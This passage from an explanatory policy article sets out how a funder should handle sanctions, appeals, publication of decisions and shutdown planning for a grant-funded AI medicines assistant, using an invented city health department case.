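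The administration is right that a funder needs a way out of a project that isn't working. A testing condition already provides one, because the funder can refuse to pay for the launch of an assistant that keeps failing its tests. This doesn't require a general power to cancel for any reason, and the department knows in advance what it has to do to get paid.

### Notice, correction, appeal and publication

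eCFR's *§ 200.342 Opportunities to object, hearings, and appeals* requires federal agencies to keep written procedures and to give a grantee accused of a breach a chance to object and provide information. The rule leaves most of the detail to the agency, so the award should specify it. FAS wants agencies to cut off repeat or egregious offenders, but also to have procedures for resolving disputes with the grantees they sanction.

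For the missing conversations, the invented funder does the following.

1. **Notice.** Within its remaining nine days, it sends the department the assessors' evidence, names the term that the department may have broken and states the most severe sanction it is considering.
2. **Time to correct.** The department has 10 days to explain the gap and 30 days to deliver a complete report. The $200,000 waits.
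3. **Appeal.** If the funder decides to impose a sanction, the department has 30 days to appeal to two people who took no part in the decision. At least one of them must understand AI testing.
4. **Publication.** The funder publishes the decision and the reasons, without patients' messages or test questions.

Suppose the records show that the missing round took place. The assistant gave five dangerous answers in Spanish, the team repaired it, and it then passed a test with new questions. If the project manager misread the clause and thought that only the final round counted, the funder should accept a corrected report, publish both scores and check the next report more closely. If the manager told the testers to delete the first round, the funder should refuse to pay the $200,000 and consider ending the grant, because even though the repaired assistant may be safe, the funder can no longer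 trust the department to report failures.

These steps take more than two months, which is too slow when patients are in danger. If the assistant is already in use, the funder should suspend its use the same day and resolve the funding dispute afterwards. Suspension protects patients and doesn't imply fault, so it needs much less proof than a penalty.

Publishing a record of sanctions is the safeguard funders most easily neglect. According to Techdirt's *Do Nature's Publishers Even Read Their Own Articles About Open Access?* (2014), neither NIH nor Wellcome would name the researchers it had sanctioned, and NIH didn't count the grants it had delayed. A funder may have good reason not to shame an individual over a late upload, but if it publishes nothing, grantees can't tell whether it treats a powerful university and a small clinic alike, and researchers can't study whether the sanctions work.

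### When the money stops but the system keeps running

Ending a grant doesn't switch off the AI it paid for. FAS warns that an inaccurate system can persist after the funding agency has left. The medicines assistant could become more dangerous if the city kept the web page online but laid off the pharmacist who answers referred questions and stopped updating the drug database.

An abrupt shutdown can also hurt people. A patient who has relied on the assistant for a year may find a dead link late at night and guess at an answer. The award therefore needs a shutdown plan from the start. In the invented grant, the department closes the assistant to new questions within 24 hours of a safety finding, or within 14 days if the money stops for another reason. The page then shows the pharmacist's telephone number and emergency advice. The department keeps the test records and incident reports so an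 investigator can still use them.

At $20,000 a month for the project team, those two weeks cost roughly $10,000. Federal rules generally disallow costs that a grantee incurs after a termination unless the agency expressly authorises them, though they can allow costs from commitments properly made beforehand (CustomsMobile, *§ 200.343*). The agency should therefore approve the shutdown costs in the award and confirm them in any termination notice.

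The city may prefer to keep the assistant running with its own money. The model clause applies only "during the grant", so nobody would then have to retest the assistant when the supplier changed the AI model. The funder can add a term requiring the department either to shut down the assistant or to commit publicly to the same tests for as long as patients use it. That promise would be harder to enforce once the funder had no money left to withhold, so the department should write the retesting duty into its contract with the supplier and get the city council to adopt it as a local rule before launch.
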